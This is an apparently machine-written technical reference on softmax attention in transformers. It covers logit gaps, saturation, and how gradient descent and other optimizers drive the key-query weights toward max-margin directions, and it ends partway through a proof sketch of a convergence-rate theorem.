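# Directional convergence of attention weights and how close softmax attention gets to selecting a single token in finite training

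## Attention logits, softmax saturation and convergence in direction

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's large language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes a vector of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. Attention layers carry information between tokens by building, for each one, a weighted mixture of vectors from the tokens in its context. Researchers have proved, for simplified layers, that unlimited training shrinks this mixture to a single token. Real training stops after a finite number of steps, so how close it gets depends on how large the gaps between the attention logits (the scores that determine the weights) become and how fast they grow.

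Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the form of attention that transformers use. Take one query token with vector $x_q$ and $T$ context tokens with vectors $x_1, \dots, x_T$. The layer multiplies $x_q$ by a trained matrix $W_Q$ to get a query vector. It multiplies each $x_i$ by a second matrix $W_K$ to get a key vector, and by a third to get a value vector $v_i$. The dot product of query and key, divided by the square root of their length $d$, is the attention logit of token $i$:

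$$z_i = \frac{(W_K x_i)^\top (W_Q x_q)}{\sqrt{d}} = x_i^\top W x_q, \qquad W = \frac{W_K^\top W_Q}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

Theorists usually treat the product $W$, the key-query matrix, as a single matrix. Some leave out the fixed divisor, which changes only the scale.

A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the $T$ logits into attention probabilities, which are positive and sum to one:

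$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{T} e^{z_j}}.$$

The output is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its probability. A layer usually runs several of these computations, called attention heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices.

Vaswani and colleagues call the softmax outputs "weights", which is also the standard word for a network's trained parameters. To avoid confusion, "weights" from here on means parameters, such as the entries of $W$, and "attention probabilities" means the softmax outputs.

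Interpretability researchers turn attention patterns into readable rules. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (Hayes, Li and Andreas, 2026) rewrote the heads of several language models as Python programs, and *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) extracted patterns from GPT-2, such as an "If" with a later "then". A rule that names one token fully describes a head only when that token receives nearly all the attention probability. Otherwise, the rule omits other tokens that also affect the output.

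### The size of W and its direction

The norm $\|W\|$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $W$. Dividing $W$ by its norm leaves a matrix of norm one, which is the direction of $W$. Suppose token $s$ has the highest logit. Its logit gap over another token $j$ then splits into two factors:

$$z_s - z_j = \|W\| \times (x_s - x_j)^\top \frac{W}{\|W\|}\, x_q.$$

The direction alone determines the second factor, and therefore which token has the largest logit and the relative sizes of the gaps between logits. The norm multiplies every gap by the same number. For example, a gap of 0.5 at norm 1 becomes 10 at norm 20.

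Multiplying $W$ by a positive constant $c$ therefore keeps the ranking of the tokens and sharpens the probabilities if $c$ is above 1. The ratio of two probabilities is $e^{z_s - z_j}$, and multiplying $W$ by $c$ raises this ratio to the power $c$. With three tokens at logits 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Multiplying $W$ by five changes the logits to 10, 5 and 0 and the probabilities to about 0.993, 0.007 and 0.00005. Lowering the softmax temperature, a number that divides all the logits, has the same effect.

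Increasing the norm of $W$ doesn't change how its direction ranks the tokens. If the direction ranks an unhelpful token first, a larger norm concentrates the probability on that token. If two tokens tie for first place, each one's probability approaches one half as the norm grows.

Large gaps also need large weights. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that the spread between the highest and lowest logit is at most

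$$2\,\sigma_Q\,\sigma_K\,\|x_q\|\,\max_i \|x_i\|,$$

where $\sigma_Q$ and $\sigma_K$ are the largest singular values of $W_Q$ and $W_K$, meaning the most that each matrix can stretch a vector. (Their version has no $\sqrt{d}$.) Transformers commonly apply layer normalization, which holds the token vectors to a standard size, just before they compute queries and keys. In that case only the two matrices are left to supply a bigger spread. Growth in the two compounds, too: as *Sessa* (2026) points out, scaling queries and keys by a common factor $c$ multiplies the logits by $c^2$, so doubling both quadruples every gap.

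### How large a gap one token needs

The simplest case to work out is one token with a logit gap $g$ over $T-1$ competitors that all have the same logit. Setting the competitors' logit to zero, the softmax formula gives the peak probability directly:

$$p_{\text{peak}} = \frac{e^{g}}{e^{g} + (T-1)} = \frac{1}{1 + (T-1)e^{-g}}.$$

For a context of 1,000 tokens, a gap of 5 gives only about 0.13. That is 130 times the uniform share of 0.001 and still leaves 87% of the probability elsewhere. A gap of 10 gives 0.957 and a gap of 15 gives 0.9997. The length of the context matters a great deal:

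| Logit gap | T = 10 | T = 1,000 | T = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.943 | 0.129 | 0.0015 |
| 10 | 0.9996 | 0.957 | 0.18 |
| 15 | 0.999997 | 0.9997 | 0.970 |
| 20 | 0.99999998 | 0.999998 | 0.9998 |

No finite gap $g$ makes the peak weight exactly 1, because $e^{-g}$ is never zero, although 32-bit arithmetic will round the weight to 1 at a gap of about 24 for 1,000 tokens. So "attention on one token" can mean either a limit that training never reaches or a chosen threshold, such as 0.95 or 0.99, that a finite training run can meet.

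Turning the formula around gives the gap that a chosen threshold requires:

$$g = \ln(T-1) + \ln\frac{p_{\text{peak}}}{1 - p_{\text{peak}}}.$$

A token gets half the attention probability when its logit exceeds each of the others by about $\ln T$, or 6.9 for 1,000 tokens. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) also gives the $\ln T$ figure. With 1,000 tokens, reaching 99% takes a gap of 11.5, and each additional nine (99.9%, and so on) adds about 2.3.

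Equal logits are the worst case for real competitors, whose logits differ. If $g$ is the gap to the strongest competitor, the others can only be weaker, so the peak is at least as high as the formula gives. Yoshihara (2026), in *Different Layers, Different Manifolds*, states a slightly looser bound, in which the probability outside the peak is at most $(T-1)e^{-g}$. *Learning Less Is More* (2026) proves that a token can hold probability $1-\epsilon$ only if the spread from the highest to the lowest logit is at least $\ln\frac{(T-1)(1-\epsilon)}{\epsilon}$, however the logits in between are arranged. For example, a head with a spread of 5 cannot put most of its probability on one of 1,000 tokens.

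Whether a head selects a single token also depends on the context length. Veličković and colleagues trained a small single-head model to find the largest item in sets of up to 16 items. The head was sharp on sets of that size, but its probabilities drifted towards uniform as the number of items was repeatedly doubled. They proved that this must happen whenever the logits stay within fixed limits, because each token's probability then falls in proportion to $1/T$.

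### Why the gradient fades near one token

Gradient descent trains $W$ by repeatedly subtracting a small multiple of the gradient, the vector of derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. Every derivative for $W$ has to pass through the softmax. The relevant quantity is the softmax Jacobian, the table of how each probability responds to each logit:

$$\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial z_j} = p_i(\delta_{ij} - p_j), \qquad J = \operatorname{diag}(p) - p\,p^\top,$$

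where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i = j$ and 0 otherwise. Put all the probability on one token and every entry of $J$ is zero.

*Echo* (2026) shows that the norm of $J$ (here, its largest singular value) is at most $2(1-m)$, where $m$ is the peak probability, so the norm approaches zero as $m$ approaches 1. The argument bounds the sum of the absolute values in each row, which is $2p_i(1-p_i)$ for row $i$. The peak's row sums to $2m(1-m)$, and every other token has $p_i \le 1-m$, so no row sum exceeds $2(1-m)$. With 1,000 tokens and equal competitors, the bound is 0.087 at a gap of 10 and 0.0006 at a gap of 15. At a gap of 5 it is uninformative, since the norm of $J$ never exceeds one half.

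Saturation is the state in which one attention probability is close to 1 and this gradient is close to 0. A formula in *Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (2025) makes the cause more intuitive. Write $b_k$ for the derivative of the loss with respect to token $k$'s probability, which measures how harmful it is to include more of that token's value vector. Then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k\Big(b_k - \sum_j p_j b_j\Big).$$

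Gradient descent raises the logits of tokens that are less harmful than the current mixture and lowers the others. Near saturation, a losing token has a tiny $p_k$, which suppresses its gradient. The winning token has a large $p_k$, but its gradient is also small because the mixture is almost entirely that token, so the difference between the two is close to zero. This happens even when the winner is the wrong token, so a head that saturates on a bad choice gets hardly any gradient to undo it.

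If the entries of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d$, so at the original transformer's $d = 64$ a typical logit would be around 8 in size. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that dot products this large push the softmax into regions with extremely small gradients, so they divided by $\sqrt{d}$, which brings the typical size back to 1 under these assumptions. The divisor is constant, so it doesn't prevent training from enlarging the query and key weight matrices.

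*Implicit Bias and Fast Convergence Rates for Self-attention* (Vasudeva, Deora and Thrampoulidis, 2024) considers a one-layer model in which all the losing tokens of an input are equally useful. In that model, the gradient for $W$ can be small, but it is exactly zero only if the best token's probability is exactly 0 or 1 in every training input. No finite $W$ produces such a probability, so no finite $W$ is a stationary point.

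### Convergence in direction

Even if the attention weights $W$ never converge, it may be possible to prove that their direction does. Directional convergence means that $W/\|W\|$ approaches a limit as training continues. The case of interest is when $\|W\|$ grows without bound.

Logistic regression is a much older and simpler prototype for all of this. It classifies points $x_n$ with labels $y_n = \pm 1$ by the sign of $w^\top x_n$, where $w$ is a vector of weights, and trains $w$ on the loss $\sum_n \log(1 + e^{-y_n w^\top x_n})$. The data are separable if some $w$ classifies every point correctly. Scaling up such a $w$ leaves every classification unchanged and lowers the loss toward zero, so no finite $w$ minimizes the loss.

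Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out where gradient descent goes in this situation. For a small enough fixed step size and any starting point, the weights after $t$ steps are

$$w(t) = \hat{w}\,\log t + \rho(t),$$

where $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost every data set. The vector $\hat{w}$ is the max-margin separator: the smallest $w$ for which $y_n w^\top x_n \ge 1$ at every point. Geometrically, it gives the boundary that keeps the greatest distance from the nearest points.

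The logarithm in the formula appears because the gradient shrinks as the margin grows. For a single example with margin $g = y\,w^\top x$, the gradient is roughly proportional to $e^{-g}$ once $g$ is large, so in suitable units $dg/dt = e^{-g}$, which gives $g = \log t$ plus a vanishing correction. The max-margin direction arises because each example contributes to the gradient in proportion to $e^{-y_n w^\top x_n}$. As $w$ grows, the examples with the smallest margins dominate the gradient and so determine the direction of $w$.

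The direction of $w(t)$ converges with an error of order $1/\log t$. The logarithm is 6.9 at a thousand steps and 13.8 at a million, so training a thousand times longer only halves the error, while the loss, which falls like $1/t$, drops by a factor of about a thousand. A training loss that looks flat at zero is therefore poor evidence that the direction has settled. Soudry and colleagues constructed an example showing that these rates are essentially tight.

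They saw similar growth in a nonlinear network trained to classify CIFAR-10 images. The norm of its weights was 13.6 after 50 passes through the data, 20.3 after 400 and 27.5 after 4,000. The eightfold increase in training added 6.7 to the norm and the following tenfold increase added 7.2, roughly as logarithmic growth would. The theorem doesn't cover that network, so this evidence is only suggestive.

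The optimizer also affects how fast the weights converge and in which direction. *Normalized* gradient descent divides each step by the gradient's norm, so steps don't shrink as the gradient does. According to *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (2026), this reduces the shortfall in margin at a rate of $1/t$ instead of $1/\log t$. Adam, which Vaswani and colleagues used to train the first transformers, rescales each weight's step separately. Soudry and colleagues ran Adam for two million passes on a small separable data set, and it did not reach the max-margin separator. The later *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* reports that Adam does reach the usual max-margin direction if the small constant in its denominator stays fixed, and maximizes a different kind of margin if the constant is absent. Both findings can hold if the constant dominates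 the denominator only once the gradients have become comparably small, which may take longer than any practical run.

*Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning* (Ji and Telgarsky, 2020) proved that directional convergence also occurs beyond linear models, in deep homogeneous networks, where multiplying all the weights by $c$ multiplies the output by a fixed power of $c$. The proof assumes that the network already classifies the training data perfectly and that training follows gradient flow, the continuous version of gradient descent. Softmax attention isn't homogeneous in $W$, because the output is still a mixture of the same value vectors however large $W$ becomes. The analogous theorems for attention, beginning with *Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism* (Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues, 2023), therefore need separate proofs.

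## What the limit theorems prove

In 2023 Tarzanagh and colleagues proved max-margin theorems for a model with one attention head, one query and a fixed output layer. The training data are $n$ inputs of $T$ tokens each, and input $i$ has a label $Y_i = \pm 1$. The same query reads every input, as a special classification token or a trained prompt vector does in practice. Write $k_{ij}$ for the key vector of token $j$ in input $i$ and $u$ for the query vector, so that the attention logit is $k_{ij}^\top u$. A fixed vector $v$ turns the attention output into one number,

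$$f(X_i) = \sum_{j=1}^{T} p_{ij}\, v^\top x_{ij},$$

and training adjusts $u$ to minimize the average of $\ell(Y_i f(X_i))$, where $\ell$ is a decreasing loss.

If the keys are the token vectors themselves and all inputs share the query token $x_q$, the logits depend on $W$ only through $u = W x_q$. If gradient descent on $W$ also starts at $u(0)x_q^\top/\|x_q\|^2$ and uses a suitably rescaled step size, $W$ equals $u(t)x_q^\top/\|x_q\|^2$ at every later step. Training $u$ is then equivalent to training $W$, and the two grow and change direction together. This equivalence doesn't cover ordinary self-attention, where each token has its own query.

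### Token scores and the margin problem

The score of a token is $\gamma_{ij} = Y_i\, v^\top x_{ij}$. This is the value $Y_i f(X_i)$ would take if attention put all its weight on that token, so a higher score means a lower loss. The optimal token of an input is the one with the highest score. The score doesn't depend on the keys, so the optimal token's key can be anywhere relative to the others, including where attention can't easily select it.

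Now pick one token $c_i$ in each input and look for the smallest query vector that gives each pick a logit gap of at least 1:

$$\hat u = \arg\min_u \|u\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad (k_{ic_i} - k_{ij})^\top u \ge 1 \ \text{ for all } i \text{ and all } j \ne c_i.$$

The direction of $\hat u$ is the max-margin direction for those picks. A vector of norm $R$ in this direction has a smallest logit gap of $R/\|\hat u\|$, the largest possible for that norm. Sometimes the problem has no solution. For example, if a token's key is an average of the other keys in its input, its logit can never exceed all of theirs, so no $u$ selects it.

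### Why the loss function hardly matters

Theorem 1 is about constrained minimizers, not gradient descent. The minimizer for a given $R$ is the $u$ with the lowest loss among all vectors of norm at most $R$. If every input has a single optimal token and some $u$ selects all of these tokens at once, the direction of the minimizer approaches the max-margin direction for the optimal tokens as $R$ grows.

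Each prediction is a mixture of fixed scores, so it stays within a fixed range, over which the slope of $\ell$ lies between two nonzero constants. The loss therefore exceeds its lowest possible value by an amount within constant factors of the largest share of probability that any input leaves on non-optimal tokens. That share shrinks exponentially with the smallest logit gap. When the norm limit is large enough, minimizing the loss therefore means making the smallest gap as large as possible.

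The classical result for logistic regression needs a loss with an exponential tail because the exponential has to come from the loss. In attention, the exponential comes from the softmax, so Tarzanagh and colleagues require only that $\ell$ be strictly decreasing, with a derivative that is bounded and reasonably smooth on bounded intervals. The logistic and exponential losses qualify, and so does $\ell(x) = -x$, which has no tail.

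The loss doesn't need to approach zero either. With $v$ fixed, the prediction can't exceed the score of the optimal token for any $u$. If all the optimal tokens have a score of 1, the logistic loss can't fall below $\ln(1+e^{-1})$, about 0.313. Larger weights bring the loss closer to this bound, but no finite $u$ reaches it, so the minimizer is still at infinity.

*Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) extends the result to squared error, which is not a decreasing loss. In a minimal attention model that must find a matching token and copy from it, the key-query matrix diverges along a max-margin direction. The theorem needs extra technical assumptions, and with squared error some data sets have finite minimizers.

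The proof of Theorem 1 also gives an idea of how large the weights must be before the exact direction matters. For a rival direction whose smallest gap is 10% smaller than the best one, the proof's bounds don't guarantee that the max-margin direction does better until a tenth of the best gap exceeds $2\ln T$ plus a constant that depends on the scores. For 1,000 tokens that requires a gap of at least 138, whereas a gap of 15 already puts 0.9997 of the probability on one token. A head can therefore select a token almost completely at weights far too small for this guarantee to apply, though the bounds are crude and the real crossover may come much sooner.

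### Gradient descent from any starting point

Theorem 2 applies to gradient descent itself, with a small enough fixed step size and any starting point. It requires all the non-optimal tokens within each input to have the same score (the equal-scores assumption). Two-token inputs satisfy this automatically. For longer inputs, it amounts to having one informative token among interchangeable filler.

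Equal scores among the non-optimal tokens matter because gradient descent favors any token with a better score than the current mixture. If the non-optimal tokens all have the same score, the mixture's score lies between theirs and the optimal token's, so only the optimal token beats it. The loss then falls when that token's logit rises relative to the others. Moving $u$ along the max-margin direction for the optimal tokens does this in every input at once, which lowers the loss from any starting point, so the model has no finite stationary point. Since gradient descent with a small step size drives the gradient to zero, $\|u\|$ must diverge.

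If the non-optimal tokens have different scores, one of them can also score above the attention-weighted average. Raising its logit then also lowers the loss, so the argument no longer holds.

A diverging norm doesn't guarantee that attention selects the optimal token, because the gradient also vanishes when that token's probability approaches 0. Theorem 2 guarantees convergence to the right max-margin direction only when the training set has a single input ($n = 1$).

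Tarzanagh and colleagues show why this strong restriction matters with a counterexample that has just two inputs of two tokens each, in two dimensions, under the logistic loss. Two different starting points lead to two different max-margin directions, and along one of these, attention becomes arbitrarily concentrated on the lower-scoring token in one of the inputs.

### Locally optimal directions

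The 2023 paper introduces locally optimal tokens to describe these other endpoints. If the margin problem for a set of picks has a solution $\hat u$, each pick's neighbors are the competitors whose logit gap from it is exactly 1 under $\hat u$. The picks are locally optimal if each one has a higher score than all its neighbors. Competitors with larger gaps can have any score.

A better token can have little effect on the gradient because it is further away than a worse one. Suppose that under $\hat u$ a worse token has a gap of 1 and a better token has a gap of 3. Scaling $\hat u$ up by five makes the gaps 5 and 15. The worse token then has about 22,000 times as much probability as the better one, so it dominates the gradient unless the difference in scores is enormous. Gradient descent therefore mainly suppresses the nearby worse token, which makes $u$ larger and suppresses the better token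 even faster.

By Theorem 3, if gradient descent starts close enough to a locally optimal direction and with a large enough norm, then $\|u\|$ diverges and the direction of $u$ converges to that of $\hat u$. The theorem holds for any number of inputs without the equal-scores assumption, and it is the closest of the four to a general account of training.

"Close enough" and "large enough" are doing a lot of work, however. The starting vector must lie in a cone around $\hat u$, meaning that the cosine of the angle between them is at least $1-\mu$, and its norm must be at least $R$. The proof takes

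$$\mu \le \frac{1}{8}\left(\frac{\min(1/2,\,\delta)}{A}\right)^2, \qquad R \ge \|\hat u\|\,\max(2,\,1/\delta)\,\ln\frac{64\,T\,\Gamma A}{g}.$$

Here $A$ is $\|\hat u\|$ times the length of the longest key, $\Gamma$ is the largest difference between two scores in the same input, and $g$ is the smallest lead of a pick over one of its neighbors. The constant $\delta$ is half the smallest difference between a neighbor's logit and a more distant competitor's logit under $\hat u$.

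Inside this cone, every logit gap is at least $\|u\|/(2\|\hat u\|)$. The condition on $R$ makes this bound at least $\ln(64T\Gamma A/g)$, so the probability outside the selected token is at most $g/(64\Gamma A)$. That is at most 1/32, because $g$ can't exceed $\Gamma$ and $A$ must be at least one half for any gap to reach 1. Every starting point the proof covers therefore already puts at least 31/32 (about 97%) of the attention probability on the selected token in every input.

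Typical values make the conditions stricter. With 1,000 tokens, $A = 5$, $\Gamma = g$ and $\delta$ at least one half, the starting gaps must be at least 12.7 and the starting direction within about 3 degrees of its limit. A later step in the proof raises $R$ further.

Theorem 3 guarantees that once attention has sharpened around a locally optimal choice, gradient descent will keep sharpening it. It can't explain how an untrained head with small weights, which gives each of 1,000 tokens about 0.1% of its attention, comes to give one token 97%. The theorem's conditions are sufficient, and gradient descent may well converge from a much wider region, but the proof doesn't show that it does.

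Theorem 4 rules out directions that aren't locally optimal as limits for the constrained minimizers. In any cone around such a direction, however narrow, the lowest-loss vectors under each norm limit never go to infinity along that direction as the limit grows. The theorem assumes that no two tokens in an input have the same score and that the keys avoid certain exact coincidences. Like Theorem 1, it is about constrained minimizers, so gradient descent could still end up in a direction that isn't locally optimal, though this happened in less than 1% of the paper's random trials.

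### Training the values as well

All four theorems keep $v$ fixed, while real training changes the values along with the attention weights. Tarzanagh and colleagues also analyze training $v$ and $u$ together under the logistic loss, but only for constrained minimizers. They show that both vectors converge to their own max-margin directions if mixing in other tokens always reduces the margin between the two labels.

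In the more general case, some inputs end up far from the boundary between the labels, where a little attention on unselected tokens barely increases the loss. For those inputs, the limiting problem requires a logit gap of at least 0 instead of 1. The theorem for this case assumes that attention selects one token per input, so it isn't evidence that attention does so.

*Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens* (2025) trains the token vectors too. After one gradient step, these vectors overlap with the output vector in an informative way. The paper then studies gradient flow on the query vector for data in which each sequence has exactly one relevant token. If the query vector converges in direction, its limit is the max-margin direction that selects the relevant tokens. The paper assumes this convergence without proving it.

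### Separate key and query matrices

Transformers train the key and query matrices separately, not their product $W$. Sheen, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied this case in *Implicit Regularization of Gradient Flow on One-Layer Softmax Attention*, using gradient flow and the exponential loss. The norm of $W$ still diverges, but $W$ now converges in direction to a matrix with the smallest nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) among all matrices that give the optimal tokens a gap of at least 1. Gradient descent on a single matrix $W$ instead minimizes the Frobenius norm, which is the norm $\|W\|$ used so far.

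The simplest case has diagonal key and query matrices. Each diagonal entry $\beta$ of $W$ is then the product of a key entry and a query entry, and it changes at a rate equal to the gradient times the sum of the squares of those two entries, so large entries grow faster. Suppose, for example, that the only constraint is $2\beta_1 + \beta_2 \ge 1$. The solution with the smallest Frobenius norm is $(0.4, 0.2)$, and the one with the smallest nuclear norm is $(0.5, 0)$. Both select the same token, but the second uses only one coordinate. Sheen and colleagues note that this bias toward low rank is consistent with the low-rank weights found in pretrained transformers.

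Their theorem needs several conditions:

- The data must be separable: each input has a unique optimal token, and a single matrix gives all the optimal tokens a logit gap of at least 1.
- The losing tokens in an input must have equal scores, although the paper says that small differences would be tolerable.
- The loss at the start must be low enough.
- The direction of $W$, scaled by its smallest logit gap, must have a limit.
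- The key and query vectors must be at least as long as the token vectors. In the original transformer they had 64 entries against 512.

The theorem avoids the two-input counterexample by limiting the initial loss. It can't be higher than the loss from putting all the attention on a losing token in one input and on the optimal token in all the others. Because gradient flow only lowers the loss, no input can then end up with all its attention on a losing token. Unlike in Theorem 3, training can start from uniform attention, but the condition is strict. With 100 inputs of 11 tokens each and the same scores in every input, uniform attention meets it only if the optimal score exceeds the others by about 51.

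For matrices that aren't diagonal, the assumptions are much more restrictive. The optimal tokens of different inputs must be orthogonal, and so must the queries. Each query must be parallel to the optimal token of its input. The losing tokens must come in pairs whose components off that axis cancel. Finally, the two matrices must start out aligned, with singular vectors that line up with the optimal tokens on the key side and with the queries on the query side, and they must share the remaining set of singular vectors. Gradient flow preserves this alignment, which reduces the problem to the diagonal one.

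These assumptions are so strong that each input constrains only its own singular value, so the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm also has the smallest Frobenius norm. The evidence that separate training changes the limit therefore comes from the diagonal theorem instead.

### Adam, Muon and multi-head attention

Large models aren't trained with plain gradient descent. Muon, a newer optimizer for weight matrices, keeps each update's singular vectors but sets all its nonzero singular values to 1. *Implicit Bias of Spectral Descent and Muon on Multiclass Separable Data* (2025) analyzed optimizers of this kind on linear models and left self-attention as an open problem.

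In *Theoretical Analysis of Muon on Transformers for Next-Token Prediction*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied that problem for a one-layer model that predicts the next token. In the first phase, they train the prediction matrix on one-token contexts so that the model learns which token predicts which label. In the second, they freeze that matrix and train $W$ from zero. If the first phase is long enough and the steps in the second are small enough, the smallest logit gap divided by the largest singular value of $W$ approaches its maximum.

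This result starts from uniform attention, unlike Theorem 3, and handles many inputs, unlike the directional part of Theorem 2. It can do so because it makes strong assumptions about the data. The token vectors must be orthonormal, and the correct token must appear in every context at least as often as any other token. There must also be a matrix that separates the correct tokens from the rest. The theorem concerns the size of the gap relative to the norm and doesn't show that $W$ converges to a single direction.

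The same paper covers Adam with a fixed constant in its denominator and shrinking steps. In that setting, the direction does converge to the same Frobenius max-margin direction as for gradient descent. As in the linear case, getting close to that limit may take longer than any practical run. *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* shows that when Adam's updates begin to resemble those of gradient descent, its classifier is still nearly optimal for a margin based on the largest single weight and can be well short of the usual max-margin solution.

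Wu and colleagues' analysis of Muon has a similar limitation, because it covers exact updates, while practical Muon approximates them with a few steps of an iterative method called Newton–Schulz. According to *From Spectral to Frobenius* (2026), the number of those steps, the polynomial they use and a small stabilizing constant all affect which margin Muon maximizes in the limit.

Multi-head attention remains a gap in this line of work. As of November 2026, Wu and colleagues list it as future work, along with deeper models, joint training of the prediction and attention matrices, and gradients from random batches of data.

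### No deadline and no guaranteed gap

Almost any behavior in a finite run is compatible with $\|W\|$ going to infinity. If one head's logit gap grows like $\ln t$ and another's grows like $\ln \ln t$, both diverge, but after a million steps the gaps are 13.8 and 2.6. With 1,000 tokens, the selected token then has 99.9% of the probability in the first head and 1.4% in the second. Theorems 1 to 4 do not distinguish between these heads. Later work, including Wu and colleagues', adds rates, though with constants that depend on the data.

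The theorems also assume training on the exact gradient over all the data, with no noise from sampling batches and nothing to limit the growth of the weights or logits. None of them includes weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step. Even a tiny penalty on the squared norm of $W$ gives the problem a finite minimizer, because better attention can reduce the loss by only a bounded amount while the penalty keeps rising as the norm grows. If a model rescales its queries and keys to a fixed size, the logits stay bounded however large the underlying matrices become.

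## How fast the direction and the selection converge

The limit theorems don't establish how fast training converges, but the speed can be calculated exactly in the smallest possible case. This case has one input with two tokens, the values and the output vector are fixed, and only $W$ is trained. The calculation below is original to this reference and uses gradient flow with the linear loss $\ell(x) = -x$.

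### What each extra nine costs

Let $D$ be the logit gap of the higher-scoring token $s$ over the other token $j$, and let $p = 1/(1+e^{-D})$ be its attention probability. If $\Delta$ is the difference between the two scores, gradient flow on $W$ changes the gap at the rate

$$\frac{dD}{dt} = c\,p(1-p), \qquad c = \Delta\,\|x_s - x_j\|^2\,\|x_q\|^2.$$

Because $1/(p(1-p)) = 2 + 2\cosh D$, integrating from $D = 0$ (uniform attention) gives

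$$2D + 2\sinh D = ct.$$

For gaps above about 3, the left side is close to $e^D + 2D$, so the gap grows like $\log t$, as the margin does in logistic regression. Using the logistic loss would change the speed only by a bounded factor, for the same reason that the choice of loss has little effect in Theorem 1.

Normalized gradient descent divides out the factor $p(1-p)$, which makes plain gradient descent slow down, so the gap rises by the same amount at every step. The table compares the two methods, using a rise of 0.01 per normalized step as an example.

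| Peak probability | Logit gap | Plain gradient flow, $ct$ | Normalized steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.20 | 13 | 220 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 108 | 460 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 1,013 | 691 |
| 99.99% | 9.21 | 10,017 | 921 |

Each additional nine in the selected token's probability takes ten times as much training as the one before under plain gradient descent, but only 230 more steps under normalized gradient descent. The optimizer therefore affects how to interpret saturation in experiments. Tarzanagh and colleagues count attention as saturated when the selected tokens' average probability is at least $1 - 10^{-5}$, and they used 1,000 steps of normalized gradient descent with a learning rate of 1. Plain gradient flow would need $ct$ of about 100,000 to reach that threshold in the two-token model.

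Longer contexts add a slow start. With $T$ orthogonal tokens of equal length, all but one of them with the same score, the same method gives

$$\frac{e^D - 1}{T-1} + 2D + (T-1)(1 - e^{-D}) = ct,$$

with a constant $c$ that differs from the two-token one by at most a factor of two. For 1,000 tokens, the best token reaches 50% at $ct = 1{,}013$ and 99% at $ct = 1{,}121$. About 90% of the time to 99% therefore goes on the climb from 0.1% to one half. During that climb the gradient is small because $p$ is small, and the loss curve can look flat although selection has hardly begun.

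### Cumulative step size

Plain gradient descent with small steps follows the same curves, with $t$ replaced by the cumulative step size, the sum of the learning rates so far. A thousand steps at a learning rate of 0.01 and ten thousand at 0.001 both give a cumulative step size of 10 and produce nearly the same gap.

Learning-rate schedules therefore limit selection. A common schedule lowers the rate from its peak to zero along half a cosine wave, so the rates add up to half the peak rate times the number of steps. With a peak rate of 0.001 and 100,000 steps, the sum is 50. If $c = 1$, the two-token gap is then 3.75 and the peak probability is 97.7%. A run ten times as long would reach 99.8%.

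Some learning-rate schedules limit the gap and the peak no matter how long training runs. If the learning rate starts at 0.1 and falls by 0.1% at every step, the cumulative step size never exceeds 100. With $c = 1$, the gap never exceeds 4.51 and the peak never exceeds 98.9%, even though the gradient always points toward a larger gap. The theorems in which $\|W\|$ diverges assume a schedule whose cumulative step size also diverges, such as a constant rate.

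Each step of normalized gradient descent moves $W$ by exactly the learning rate, so the norm can grow by at most the cumulative step size. If a cosine schedule adds up to 50 and the tokens are orthogonal with length one, this allows a two-token gap of about 70, compared with less than 5 for plain gradient descent on the same schedule.

### A rate for many inputs

With one input and two tokens, the gradient always points the same way, so the calculation can't show how fast a direction converges. Vasudeva and colleagues proved a finite-time convergence rate for many inputs. They train $W$ by normalized gradient descent on the exponential loss, with a fixed step length $\eta$ and a fixed output vector. The initial weights must be small but can point in any direction, so training can start from nearly uniform attention.

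The assumptions on the data are demanding. The equal-scores assumption of Theorem 2 still applies. Tokens from different inputs must also be nearly orthogonal, except that optimal tokens from inputs with the same label must point in similar directions. The overlap between the other tokens can be at most $1/(4nT\Upsilon)$ of a token's squared length, where $\Upsilon$ depends on the scores and equals $e \approx 2.7$ in the paper's example.

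For 100 inputs of 10 tokens each, the condition limits the overlap to about 1/10,900. Two random directions in $d$ dimensions typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{d}$, so random token vectors would need more than 100 million entries. Vasudeva and colleagues present the assumptions as sufficient but not necessary. Smaller vectors may well work in practice, but the theorem doesn't cover them.

Let $W_{\text{mm}}$ be the matrix that solves the max-margin problem for the optimal tokens. After a starting time $t_0$, the theorem guarantees that

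$$\left\langle \frac{W_t}{\|W_t\|}, \frac{W_{\text{mm}}}{\|W_{\text{mm}}\|} \right\rangle \ge 1 - \frac{C}{t^{3/4}}.$$

The left side is the cosine of the angle between the two matrices, treated as long vectors, which serves as their correlation. The norm of $W_t$ grows in proportion to $t$ and lies between $\eta t/(4B^2\Lambda)$ and $2\eta t$, where $B$ is the length of the longest token and $\Lambda = \|W_{\text{mm}}\|$.

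The upper bound on the norm follows immediately from the fixed step length. For the lower bound, the proof shows that every step advances along $W_{\text{mm}}$ by at least $1/(2B^2\Lambda)$ of the step's length.

The harder part is to show that the steps turn $W_t$ toward $W_{\text{mm}}$. The proof rescales $W_t$ to the size of $W_{\text{mm}}$ and sorts the inputs by their smallest logit gap:

- In the first group, the smallest gap is below 1 or barely above it.
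- In the second, it is slightly larger.
- In the third, it is comfortably above 1.

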